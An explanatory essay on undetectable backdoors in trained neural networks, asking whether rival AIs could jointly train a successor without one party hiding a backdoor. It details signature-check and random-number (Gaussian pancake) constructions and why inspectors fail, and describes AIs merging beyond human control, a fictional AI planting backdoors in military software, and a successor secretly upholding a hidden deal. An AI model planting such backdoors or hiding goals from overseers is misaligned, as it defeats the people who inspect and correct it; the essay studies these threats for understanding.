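# Undetectable backdoors and the certification of a jointly trained successor AI

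## How rival AIs would build a successor together

Two AI agents with conflicting goals could settle the conflict by building a successor AI that serves a compromise between them, then handing it everything they control. Writers on AI strategy have discussed such mergers since 2008, mainly because they might let AIs cooperate far more easily than people or states do. The plan works only if each agent knows what it is handing its resources to. If the agents write the successor as a program, they can read it. But if they train it, as developers train today's leading AI systems, they get a mass of numbers in which one of them may have hidden a backdoor, a way to take control later. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical inspection can find a backdoor in some kinds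 of model.

### Why merge at all

In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compared two ways for companies to work together. They can trade, which brings the costs of bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing deals because each company keeps information from the other. Or they can merge, which removes some of those costs but adds the permanent cost of getting managers and staff to act in the owners' interest. AIs might avoid this last problem. They could build a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions (a utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it) and transfer all their information and physical assets to it, leaving nobody to supervise. They would do all their checking once, during construction. Dai thought this would be much easier than establishing what code an existing AI is running, but he gave no argument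 for that claim, and it may not hold when the successor is trained.

Dai's later essay *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* points out that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, and that an AI that humans can shut down or alter might be unable to merge with one that they can't. In the terms of *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the successor is a device for credible commitment, meaning a commitment that others believe will be kept. The same work warns that such commitments can also block recourse when something goes wrong. This warning applies fully here, because agents that have given up their resources and shut down cannot take anything back.

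Within two months, Dai (2008) raised a problem with the weighted average in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*. Dai imagined one AI that wants at least 60% of the universe made into paperclips and another that wants at least 60% made into staples, each indifferent to anything less. At most one can succeed, and both could fail, for instance by fighting or by converting half each. A successor that maximises the sum of their utilities will pursue whichever goal has the better odds, even if the difference is tiny. If the odds are 95% for paperclips and 94% for staples, merging would reduce the staple AI's chance of success to zero, so it refuses. A fair coin toss between the two goals would give each side a chance of about 47%, which both might accept. But an agent that maximises expected utility never prefers a toss between two options to the better option, so a standard successor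 would have no reason to make the toss. One later suggestion was to hold the lottery before building the successor and use the result to set the weights of the average.

Differences in belief cause a similar problem. In Dai's second example, two AIs find a locked safe. Its contents are worth 3 units to each of them, an attempt at the lock costs money worth 2, and each is 90% sure of a different combination. Acting alone, each would try the lock, because it expects to get 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A successor that averages their beliefs gives each combination a 45% chance and expects only 1.35, so it would leave the safe shut, and neither AI agrees to merge. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) formalizes the case of two players with different beliefs and goals who build one machine to act for both. It derives a recursion that the machine's policy must satisfy to be Pareto optimal,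 meaning that no other policy would be better for one player without being worse for the other. Under this recursion, the priority given to each player shifts over time. The parties therefore have to bargain over a whole decision procedure, and each must then verify that the machine follows it.

### Secure joint construction

Dai later described the merger in more detail and called it secure joint construction. The agents exchange proposals until they agree on a decision algorithm. They build a machine that runs it, each watching the work, then transfer their resources to the machine and shut down. Dai adapted this from Tim Freeman's suggestion for how an AI could prove what code it runs. The AI would let the other party watch the construction of a replacement that runs known code, then hand its resources to the replacement and switch itself off. In Dai's version, both parties do this with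 the same replacement.

A critic asked for a model precise enough to program, and Dai replied with a small game that assumes a trustworthy construction service.

1. Each player sends the service a text.
2. The service builds one machine for each distinct text it receives, with that text as the machine's program.
3. Each player may transfer its resources to a machine, which then makes all of that player's moves.
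4. The machines, and any players who kept their resources, play an ordinary game against each other.

In an example where the ordinary game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other side gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other side does, so without enforcement both end up with 1. With the service available, there is an equilibrium (no player gains by changing only its own choice) in which both players send the same text and both transfer. The text is an instruction to cooperate if every player transferred and to defect otherwise.

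Player A gains nothing by breaking the agreement in either of two ways. If A sends the agreed text but keeps its resources, the machine controls only B's moves, so it defects, and A gets at most 1 instead of the 3 it could have had. If A sends a different text and moves its resources to a private machine, the machine built from the agreed text still controls only B's moves and defects.

B is also protected, because if it transfers and A cheats, B still gets at least the 1 point it would have had with no deal. Dai generalized this. The parties can program the machine so that if B fails to transfer, it acts exactly as A would have, and if A fails to transfer, it acts exactly as B would have. It carries out the compromise only if both transfer. Whoever transfers first therefore loses nothing under Dai's clause, which addresses other participants' worry that the first party could lose everything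 to a partner who then holds back.

Participants in the same discussion worked out which outcomes the mechanism can enforce. In their version, each player names a joint plan and a fallback. If the plans match, the players carry out the plan; otherwise, each plays its fallback. Any plan that gives every player at least its security level, the most it can guarantee itself however the others play, can then be an equilibrium. They found that agents who read each other's source code can reach the same set of outcomes, provided joint plans may include lotteries. In the example above, the security level is 1, so many compromises qualify and the mechanism does not pick one. Dai intended this, because he wanted a replacement for courts and left bargaining as a separate problem.

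### A written successor and a trained one

The players in this model never examine a machine. They agree on a text and rely on the service to build what it specifies. Dai's critic had wanted a harder example, in which two programs are disposed to agree but no analysis of their code could establish it. This is a serious obstacle for existing programs because, by Rice's theorem, no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do. Agents that build a new program can instead choose one simple enough for both to understand.

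That freedom largely disappears when the successor is a neural network. A neural network is a long calculation made of simple steps. It takes an input as a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple function (one common choice replaces negative values with zero) and repeats the process through many layers. Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Training sets them by making small corrections over and over. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, write the rule for a learning agent in this form:

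$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \alpha \nabla J(\theta_k)$$

Here θ is the list of all the weights, k counts the steps, J is the score the agent should maximise, ∇J is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the score fastest, and α sets the size of the step. Training software usually picks the starting weights at random, and it often uses more random numbers during training, for example to shuffle the data. Cryptographers call these random numbers coins.

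Now let two agents agree on a complete training recipe R: the architecture of the network, the data and their order, the code, the objective and the source of the coins. If r stands for the coins, the successor is

$$\theta = \mathrm{Train}(R, r)$$

When the agents agree on R, they fix the probability of each possible network, but they don't know which one they will get or how it will behave. Even an agent that trained the network itself, with coins it trusts, has a list of numbers in which the compromise is not written out. So a party that receives a finished θ must ask separately whether it came from R with honest coins and whether a network that did would keep to the deal. Neither question arises with a short written program, because the program that runs is the text the parties approved.

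Lin and colleagues describe why it is hard for agents to base their choices on each other's policies when those policies are neural networks. The weights are a high-dimensional list without readable structure, and many different lists can produce the same behaviour, so feeding one network's weights into another takes a great deal of computation and is ill-defined. They instead represent each policy as source code and have a large language model interpret it. They report success on small coordination games and on a grid world where agents gather food together. These results support the written successor in worlds of that size, but they are little evidence about an AI that has to manage all the resources of two powerful agents.

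A sceptic in the online debate about AI cooperation objected that expecting AIs to coordinate by reading each other's code sounds like expecting humans to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. Copying an AI and running it through test scenarios would not obviously help either, since AIs would find it as hard as humans do to build a convincing test environment. Dai answered part of this objection by suggesting that AIs might isolate the part of a network that encodes their goals and train the successor on a weighted average of two such parts. If most AIs could not do so, those with cleanly separable goals could still merge, gain from it and outcompete the rest. Even if this prediction about which designs will win came true, it would not be enough, because each party would still have to ask what else went into the successor's training.

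### A fictional merger: Consensus-1

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shows something like this proposal in operation. Three AIs called Agent-4, Deep-2 and Elara-3 come close to open war at the end of 2027. They agree to divide space, with half going to Deep-2, a quarter to Agent-4, and a quarter to Elara-3 on behalf of the United States and its allies. To enforce the agreement, they design a new AI, Consensus-1, which publicly polices an arms control treaty between governments and secretly upholds the division of space as well. Consensus-1 must run on most of the world's AI chips, which takes most of a year to arrange because manufacturers first have to produce chips that can run nothing else. Unlike the AIs in Dai's proposal, the three do not shut down, but they do stake their futures on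 the new system.

Once Consensus-1 is in place, the AIs are fairly certain that the deal is among its goals, though "not entirely confident", because alignment is difficult. Their doubt is about whether training produced what the designers intended. The story doesn't consider whether one designer intended something different from the others, although Agent-4 spends part of the previous year planting backdoors in any military software it can reach. According to the commentary after the story, the AIs are right to trust Consensus-1 because they designed it, while many world leaders trust it wrongly and suffer for it. That would be a fair reason for a single designer, but each of the three designers also has to trust the contributions of two rivals, and joint authorship gives no assurance about those.

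### Backdoors and hard problems

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the danger with a bank that hires an outside firm to train a network to approve or reject loan applications. The bank tests the network on applications that the firm has never seen, and it does well. But the firm has built in a backdoor and kept the backdoor key secret. With the key, the firm can take any application and work out a slight change, perhaps in the last digits of the sum requested, that makes the network approve it. The firm could sell this as a service to people with bad credit. Spot checks don't protect the bank, because the altered applications are far too rare to turn up among ordinary ones.

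When rival AIs build a successor together, the planter of a backdoor would be one of them, and the altered input that activates it might be a pattern in what the successor observes, which would make it start to favour the planter. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, lists the training labels, the training inputs, the random numbers and the weights themselves, among other places where a planter could insert a backdoor. The random numbers are the most troublesome for a joint project, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that for certain simple networks a planter can run the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data, tamper only with the random numbers, and still plant a backdoor that an inspector who has all the weights has no practical way to detect.

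"No practical way" means that no efficient algorithm exists. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. For an input of size 200, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs 8 million of them, which a laptop can do in an instant. One that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, which is out of reach for any computer. A hardness assumption is the belief that a particular problem has no efficient algorithm. The backdoors in simple networks rely on such assumptions about two problems. One is finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space of many dimensions. The other is finding a group of mutually connected points that someone has hidden in a large random network. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard, but researchers believe both are because long effort has produced no efficient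 algorithm. They trust the digital signatures that protect online payments for a similar reason.

If the cryptographic assumption behind a backdoor is true, even agents much more intelligent than humans can't find the backdoor by looking harder, because there is no efficient algorithm for them to discover. If the assumption is false, a clever enough inspector may discover such an algorithm and use it to find the backdoor. A planter can't be sure that its rival hasn't already done so. The definition of undetectability also concerns how running time grows, not how long one particular job takes, so an inspector with enough computers may find a backdoor hidden behind too small a problem.

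## What makes a backdoor undetectable

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a definition of undetectability modelled on those used in cryptography. A backdoor is undetectable only if no efficient inspector can tell the planter's models from the ones honest training would have produced, even with a method not yet invented. Before then, most researchers called a backdoor undetectable if existing detectors missed it. They kept publishing better detectors and better backdoors, and nobody could tell how the contest would end.

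### Train, Backdoor and Activate

The definition involves three algorithms. One of them, Train, is the honest training algorithm. In the loan example, it takes past applications and returns a classifier h, a model that labels each application +1 for approval or −1 for rejection. For rival AIs building a successor, Train would be the training procedure they agreed on, run with honestly generated random bits.

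Backdoor is the planter's substitute for Train. It uses the same kind of data and returns a classifier h̃, which the planter hands over, and a backdoor key, which the planter keeps. The planter runs Activate later, once it wants to change a decision. Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns an altered input x′ for which

$$\|x' - x\| \le \gamma \quad \text{and} \quad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$$

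Here γ is a preset limit on the distance between the original input and the altered one. The other condition means that the decision changes. Both conditions must hold for every x in a stated set of inputs. If the model outputs a number between −1 and 1 instead of a yes or no, Activate also takes a target value, and the output must be close to it. The key may include a full copy of the model, so the planter can study it when working out how to alter an input.

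Training also takes a number n, the security parameter, which sets the size of the cryptographic problem that protects the backdoor. In practice, an input must be longer than n bits to hold the trigger.

### The inspector's game

In a hypothetical test, a referee tosses a fair coin, runs Train on heads and Backdoor on tails, and gives the resulting model to an inspector, who must say which algorithm produced it. The inspector may know both algorithms in full, so a planter gains nothing by keeping its method secret. Only the result of the toss, the key, and the random numbers used to generate the key stay hidden.

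Write A for the inspector's procedure, and let A output 1 when it flags a model as backdoored. Its distinguishing advantage is

$$\left| \Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1] \right|$$

An inspector who flags 53% of backdoored models and 50% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.03. In the referee's game, this inspector is right 51.5% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient inspector has a negligible advantage. In cryptography, a quantity is negligible if it eventually falls below 1 divided by any fixed power of n. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) gives 1/2ⁿ and 1/n^(log log n) as examples of negligible quantities, and 1/n¹⁰ as an example of one that is not. These labels can mislead at any particular value of n. For n = 200, 1/n¹⁰ is about 10⁻²³, which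 is too small to measure, while the negligible quantity 1/n^(log log n) is about 1 in 5.6 million (with logarithms to base 2).

The difficulty of the game depends on what the inspector can see. A bank that only measures accuracy on a sample of old applications sees very little. For that case, Goldwasser and colleagues define "statistic-access" undetectability, which is less demanding than their two main definitions. It requires only that averages such as the error rate be nearly equal for honest and backdoored models.

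A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient inspector who can choose inputs and read the outputs has more than a negligible advantage in distinguishing the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. It is white-box undetectable if the same holds for an inspector who has the complete description of the model, including every weight. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) explains why white-box undetectability is so much harder to achieve. If the inspector can only query the model, the planter can build any decision rule into it, because the inspector can't see inside. When the inspector has the weights, the whole set must look like the product of an honest run, so the planter can't include a visible rule that checks for a trigger.

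If a backdoor is white-box undetectable, backdoored models must pass any efficient test almost as often as honest models do. Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to robustness, meaning that small changes to an input never flip the decision. Suppose a training method always produces robust classifiers. A planter with a white-box undetectable backdoor for that method can produce a classifier in which a small change flips the decision on any input, and no efficient examination of the weights will distinguish it from a robust one.

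### Inspectors with unlimited computing power

All of this assumes an efficient inspector. Suppose instead that the inspector has unlimited computing power, and that honest training produces one of three networks, A, B or C, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, while the planter's procedure produces them with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. The best test flags only C. It flags 30% of the planter's networks and 20% of the honest ones, for an advantage of 0.1. More computing can't improve on this, because the inspector receives a single network and either procedure could have produced any of the three.

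The total variation distance gives this ceiling for any two procedures. If P(θ) is the probability that honest training produces the network θ, and Q(θ) is the probability that the planter's procedure does, the distance is

$$d_{TV}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_\theta |P(\theta) - Q(\theta)|$$

In the example, this is half of 0.1 + 0 + 0.1, or 0.1. For continuous weights, an integral replaces the sum. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) call a backdoor statistically undetectable if the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, with all weights included, shrinks towards zero as the models grow.

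This does not imply white-box undetectability, although it sounds like a stronger property. Bogdanov and colleagues plant their backdoor in the random first layer of a network, which compresses n input values into a smaller number m. They prove that no test can have an advantage much above √(m/n). They also prove that a simple test comes close to this limit, which adds up the squares of the weights in the first layer and checks whether the total is slightly low. If the layer compresses 10,000 values into 100, √(m/n) is 0.1. The exact advantage depends on constants, but it shrinks much too slowly to be negligible, so this backdoor fails the white-box definition of 2022. The 2022 backdoors meet that definition, but their proofs cover only efficient inspectors, so a planter who uses them instead might leave a trace that is plain to an inspector with enough computing power.

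### A checksum in the loan form

The crudest way to backdoor the loan classifier is with a password. Kalavasis and colleagues describe a model that checks the low-order digits of the input for a fixed string and, if it is there, outputs whatever decision the neighbouring digits specify. The password is visible to anyone who reads the code, and whoever has it can use it on every application.

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a checksum, a short calculation on the input whose result must match a stored value. Whoever plants the backdoor divides the numbers in the input into n groups and draws a secret pattern of n bits, one for each group. Their version uses whether each number is negative, but odd and even digits also work and suit a loan form better.

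Suppose an application contains the twelve low-order digits 314 159 265 358, and the secret pattern is odd, odd, even, even. The digits in the four groups add up to 8, 15, 13 and 16, so the groups 314 and 265 don't match the pattern. The firm tells the customer to change them to 315 and 266, so that all four groups match. A switch in the network then overrides the classifier and outputs the decision that one further digit specifies. With n groups, the firm never has to change more than n + 1 digits, and each change is tiny.

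With four groups, one ordinary application in 16 would match the pattern by accident, and the bank would soon notice. With n groups the chance is 1 in 2ⁿ, and Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a value such as n = 2,048. That is already enough to defeat an inspector who can only query the classifier. Every answer is the same as the honest classifier's until a query happens to match the pattern, and the probability of a match in 10³⁰ queries is below 10⁻⁵⁸⁰.

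An inspector who can look inside the network can detect the checksum backdoor and learn how to use it, because the groups and the pattern are both there. A party that sees enough altered applications can learn the same without looking inside, because the altered applications all satisfy the same pattern. If a party plants this backdoor in the successor and uses it a few times where a rival can watch, the rival may gain the same control over the successor.

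### Triggers that teach an observer nothing

A careful planter therefore wants a non-replicable backdoor, one whose used triggers do not help an observer make new ones. The definition compares two observers. One has the model and can also ask for altered versions of as many inputs as it likes (up to some power of n), choosing each request in the light of the answers so far. The other has only the model. Each must produce a pair of inputs that lie close together but receive different decisions. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient observer who sees triggers, there is an efficient observer without them who succeeds almost as often:

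$$p_{\text{with triggers}} - p_{\text{without}} \le \text{a negligible amount}$$

The comparison is necessary because many ordinary classifiers already have adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake. An observer may be able to find these even when the classifier has no backdoor, so these classifiers could not satisfy a rule that observers must never find an input and its altered version.

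The definition by Goldwasser and colleagues also disqualifies any answer that reuses an altered input the observer has already seen. Otherwise, the observer could pair an altered input it had received with an unaltered neighbour and present the pair as a discovery.

### Replacing the checksum with a signature

To make the backdoor non-replicable, Goldwasser and colleagues replace the checksum with a digital signature. The owner uses a secret signing key to compute the signature, a string of bits that depends on both the key and the message being signed. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public verification key. In a secure scheme, an efficient forger without the signing key has only a negligible probability of producing a new valid signature, even after seeing valid signatures on many messages of its own choice.

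In the loan example, the backdoor would work like this.

1. The firm trains an ordinary classifier h, or takes one that someone else has trained. It generates the two keys, keeps the signing key as its backdoor key and writes the verification key into the network.
2. It treats each application as three parts: w, which holds the applicant's details and the leading digits of the numbers; a single bit y; and σ, the n low-order bits that will hold a signature.
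3. For each application, the network computes the ordinary decision and also checks whether σ is a valid signature on w and y together. If it is, the output is +1 when y is 0 and −1 when y is 1. Otherwise, the output is the decision of h.
4. When a customer pays for approval, the firm sets y to 0, signs w and y, and tells the customer which low-order digits to write.

In symbols, the backdoored classifier is

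$$\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature on } (w, y) \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The altered application differs from the original in at most n + 1 bits. Another customer can't reuse the signature, because it is valid only for the original applicant's name, income and address.

This construction implies that if one-way functions exist, then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can take a typical output and find an input that produces it. Cryptographers can build secure signatures from any one-way function, and the existence of such functions is about the weakest assumption they work with. The planter needs no access to the training data, so in a joint project, whichever party last handled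 the weights could add the check to a finished successor.

The backdoored classifier and h give the same output on every input that doesn't contain a valid signature. An inspector who can only make queries, and who doesn't have the signing key, would therefore have to forge a signature to notice a difference. So the chance of catching the backdoor is no greater than the chance of breaking the signature scheme. The backdoored classifier is also almost exactly as accurate as h, because ordinary applications almost never contain valid signatures. If they often did, a forger could produce one just by sampling applications.

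To see why the backdoor is non-replicable, suppose an observer has seen many altered applications and then produces a new successful pair. If the new altered application contains a valid signature, the observer has forged it, which can happen only with negligible probability. (The scheme must also prevent anyone from turning a valid signature into a different valid signature on the same message, because that would count as a new trigger.) Otherwise, the pair exploits some ordinary weakness of h, and an observer who had seen no altered applications could have found such a pair too. That observer could replace the planter's verification key with its own, sign as many practice applications as it wanted, and run the same search on the modified network. The weakness would be present in both versions of the network because it has nothing to do with signatures.

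Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built this backdoor for image classifiers. They hid a message and a 512-bit signature in the least significant bits of the pixel values, where people can't see them, and ran a signature check beside a standard network. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the clean network's accuracy was 92.26%. The backdoored network's accuracy was 92.29% when the signature was in the wrong place and 0.80% when it was in the right place. Misplacing one pixel stopped the trigger from working.

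Their experiment also shows roughly how much space a signature needs. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, enough for a 512-bit signature, but a signature from a scheme designed to resist quantum computers is about 19,000 bits long and fitted only in larger pictures. Even the 512-bit signature would be hard to fit in a loan form, because it would take up 155 decimal digits, far more than the low-order digits of a few amounts can provide. A successor that receives video or long documents would give a planter plenty of space.

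The backdoor also slowed responses. With the long signature, extracting the hidden data took up to 25.8 times as long as running the smallest network timed. The black-box definition gives the inspector outputs but no response times, so the theorem doesn't protect whoever plants the backdoor against an inspector who measures them.

### Seeing a backdoor and finding its trigger

An inspector that opens the network finds the verification key, which was designed to be public. The key lets the inspector check signatures but not make them. Any input on which h and the backdoored version differ must contain a valid signature, so the inspector can't find such an input even when it can examine both. This is a stronger guarantee than black-box undetectability requires.

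The inspector may well find the signature check itself, because an ordinary classifier has no reason to contain one. Goldwasser and colleagues concede that someone with the weights may be able to tell that the model has a backdoor. They show how to implement some signature checks as a network only four layers deep, which should look more like the product of ordinary training, but they have no proof that it would escape detection. Other researchers later hid the check by obfuscation, which makes a program unreadable without changing what it computes.

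An inspector can know that a backdoor exists but be unable to trigger it or tell what it was built to do. The inspector may also not know whether the person who planted it meant harm. Ngo and colleagues use nearly the same circuit for innocent purposes, such as letting an owner prove that a stolen model is theirs. Rivals building a successor together can avoid arguing over motives if their recipe lists every component, because an unlisted signature check is then a breach whatever its purpose.

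An inspector can also find a working trigger and still not know whether anyone planted it. The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues lets its holder alter any input so that the output barely changes, although such an alteration would normally change it a good deal. An inspector with unlimited computing power could find a suitable alteration by trying them all. But such alterations almost certainly exist for honest networks of the same kind too, and no efficient algorithm can find them in either case. The planter's only advantage is that it already knows one, because it chose the alteration first and built the first layer around it.

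The 2022 definitions do not require the key to give its holder any power that others lack. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the 2022 work never examined whether someone without the key could find equally good alterations. They report that for one of its backdoors planted through the coins, an efficient algorithm without the key can do better than the key holder. They therefore measure the strength of their own backdoor as the smallest change in output that any efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the largest change that the key holder has to accept. A ratio above 1 means that the key gives its holder an advantage, and theirs grows exponentially with n/m, the degree of compression. The signature backdoor doesn't have this problem if h is robust, because then anyone without the key would have to forge a signature to flip a decision.

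### What undetectability does not mean

Undetectability is relative to a stated honest distribution, the range of models that Train would produce. Kalavasis and colleagues construct a backdoor that is white-box undetectable and non-replicable, and it works with any method of training a network. But in their setting, the honest procedure also obfuscates each network before releasing it. If the agreed recipe called for a plain trained network, an obfuscated one would be easy to distinguish. Parties who allow unreadable components in their recipe, perhaps to protect trade secrets, give someone a place to hide a backdoor. The comparison also doesn't show whether an honestly trained successor would keep to the deal.

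The proofs also need problems that are hard in nearly every randomly drawn case, not just in some cases. Kalavasis and colleagues illustrate this with satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by some choice of true and false for its variables. A planter could try to build a formula into the network as a lock that opens for anyone who supplies a solution. Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm solves every formula, but an inspector needs to solve only the one in the network, and formulas that a planter can generate along with their solutions might be easy to solve. One-way functions are, by definition, hard to invert in nearly every randomly drawn case, though nobody has proved that they exist.

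An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. The bank could round every amount before running the classifier, which would destroy any signature in the last digits without the bank having to detect it. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a planter who expects interference can protect the signature with an error-correcting code, which allows a damaged message to be recovered. The defence then works only if the bank changes the input more than the planter allowed for. The signature check can also survive further training of the network.

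Finally, the definitions cover the model as delivered and don't guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden once the planter has used it. After a fraudulent approval, the bank's files contain an application with a valid signature in its low-order digits. If the bank has the weights and has spotted the signature check, it can run the check on every stored application, and a single match proves that someone held the signing key. Without the weights, it can resubmit old approvals with their low-order digits changed and look for any that turn into rejections. With some of the backdoors planted through the coins, Activate adds the key to the input, so anyone who has both the original and the altered version can recover the key by subtraction. After finding the fraud, the bank could call in the loan and sue the firm. Agents that have shut down can't respond in this way, and their rival may need to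 use its backdoor only once.

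## Backdoors planted through the random numbers of training

A backdoor planted through the random numbers used in training adds no component that a rival could spot in the weights, as a signature check would. The planter trains the agreed network on the agreed data with the agreed code, and a rival could confirm all of this without noticing anything wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues give constructions for two simple kinds of network. These backdoors are the most troubling for parties building a successor together, because agreeing on every other part of the training does not rule them out.

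### Random Fourier features

The main construction applies to random Fourier features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007 as a way to approximate kernel methods with less computation. Kernel methods classify an input by its similarity to known examples. The network has a single hidden layer, and training takes three steps.

1. For each of m features, the trainer draws a direction g, a list with one random number for every number in the input. Each comes from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The trainer also draws a starting phase b between 0 and 1.
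2. To compute a feature for an input x, the network multiplies each number in x by the matching number in g and adds up the products. This sum is written ⟨g, x⟩. The network then adds b, treats the total as a number of turns around a circle, and takes the cosine of that angle.
3. The trainer chooses an output weight w for each feature, so that the weighted sum of the features has the right sign for as many training examples as possible.

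The finished classifier is

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\left( \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big( 2\pi ( \langle g_i, x \rangle + b_i ) \big) \right)$$

where sgn gives +1 for a positive sum and −1 for a negative one. The data affect only the output weights. The directions and phases come from the coins and stay as the trainer drew them. The planter changes how it draws the directions and does the rest honestly, so the backdoor works with any method of choosing the output weights, including methods designed to make the classifier robust.

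### Continuous Learning With Errors

The planter needs directions that look like ordinary normal draws but share a secret regularity. It can get them from a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang introduced in 2021. A solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a list of d standard normal numbers and z lies between 0 and 1. Either z is random and has nothing to do with y, or

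$$z = \gamma \langle y, s \rangle + e \pmod 1$$

Here s is a secret direction of length 1, γ is a scale factor, e is a small random error, and "mod 1" means that only the fractional part is kept. The solver has to determine which kind of pairs it received.

Now suppose the planter generates pairs of the second kind, keeps those with z close to ½, and throws away the z values. For each remaining y, the number γ⟨y, s⟩ is close to a half-integer such as 0.5, 7.5 or −2.5. At right angles to s, these lists are spread out like any normal draws. Along s, they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, so researchers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". The planter uses the lists as its directions g and keeps the vector k = γs as its backdoor key. For every direction,

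$$\langle g, k \rangle \approx j + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where j is a whole number that varies from one direction to the next.

The layers are very close together. Neighbouring layers are about 1/γ apart, and the proof of hardness requires γ to be at least 2√d. With d = 100, the spacing is at most about 0.05, while the cloud is several units across.

Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm for their problem would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding fairly short vectors in any lattice. Someone planting a backdoor wants this kind of guarantee, because it means that randomly drawn cases of their problem are hard if the lattice problem is hard in the worst case. Collins and colleagues add that Neekon Vafa, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and others later gave a simpler proof that also rests on the difficulty of lattice problems for ordinary computers.

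A key of length 2√d would be a large change if d were the size of the whole input. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore hide the layers in a small subset of the input positions and fill the rest of each direction with ordinary normal draws. If the input has a million numbers, for example, the key can change only 100 of them, each by about 2. But a smaller trigger weakens the protection, because the lattice problem that hides the key then has only about 100 dimensions.

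### How the key flips the answer

To activate the backdoor, the planter adds k to the input. Each feature's phase then moves by ⟨g, k⟩, which is some number of whole turns plus half a turn. The whole turns make no difference to a cosine, and the half turn reverses its sign:

$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g, x\rangle + b + j + \tfrac12)\big) = -\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g, x\rangle + b)\big)$$

Take a loan classifier with three features and an applicant whose phases are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.85 turns.

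| Output weight | Phase before (turns) | Cosine before | Turns added by the key | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 3.5 | −0.81 |
| −0.4 | 0.30 | −0.31 | −1.5 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.5 | −0.59 |

The weighted sum changes from 0.70 to −0.70, so the classifier now rejects an application it would have approved. Adding the key a second time restores the original decision. In an honest network, the same vector would move the three phases by unrelated amounts. If they moved by 3.1, −1.2 and 0.2 turns, the sum would be 0.12 and the classifier would still approve the application.

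In practice, the products are only close to half-integers. If the key adds 3.502 turns to the first feature, its cosine becomes −0.802 instead of −0.809. Such errors accumulate over many features and can prevent a flip when the original sum is near zero. The proof therefore assumes that the sum is never too close to zero, and the planter must make the layers thin enough for the margin it expects.

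### Why inspection and disclosure don't help

Suppose someone had an efficient test that could tell these backdoored networks from honest ones. Given a batch of lists drawn from either the normal distribution or the pancake distribution, they could use the lists as the first layer of a network, train the output weights and run the test on the network. The result would show which distribution the lists came from. Every step is efficient, so this would solve a problem that researchers believe has no efficient solution. The argument works for any training data and any way of choosing the output weights.

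Several practical detectors use spectral tests, which look for directions in which a set of numbers varies more than it should. A spectral test on the first-layer weights would find no such direction. The outer pancakes contain fewer points than the central ones, in the proportions of the bell curve, so the mean and variance along the secret direction are almost exactly 0 and 1. The pancakes are visible only along almost exactly that direction, and in 100 dimensions there are far too many directions to try. Goldwasser and colleagues also cite results for closely related problems that rule out efficient detection by a broad family of methods based on averages over the data.

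An inspector with unlimited computing power could try every candidate key and recognise the right one, because it gives a value close to a half-integer for every direction.

Demanding the random numbers does not help a rival detect the backdoor. The planter can hand them all over, because they are the directions and phases, which anyone can already read in the first layer. The argument above shows that an inspector who has these numbers still cannot tell whether the network has a backdoor. If the rival asks instead for a mathematical proof that the planter ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, the planter can supply a valid one. The rival learns something about the backdoor only if the proof also covers how the planter drew the random numbers.

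### An implementation from September 2026

Goldwasser and colleagues published no code. Collins and colleagues built the Fourier backdoor using only two standard Python libraries for numerical work. They wrote two methods for drawing the directions. The default method draws pairs and discards most of them. The optional method discards none, because it picks a layer at random with the right probabilities and then picks a position within it.

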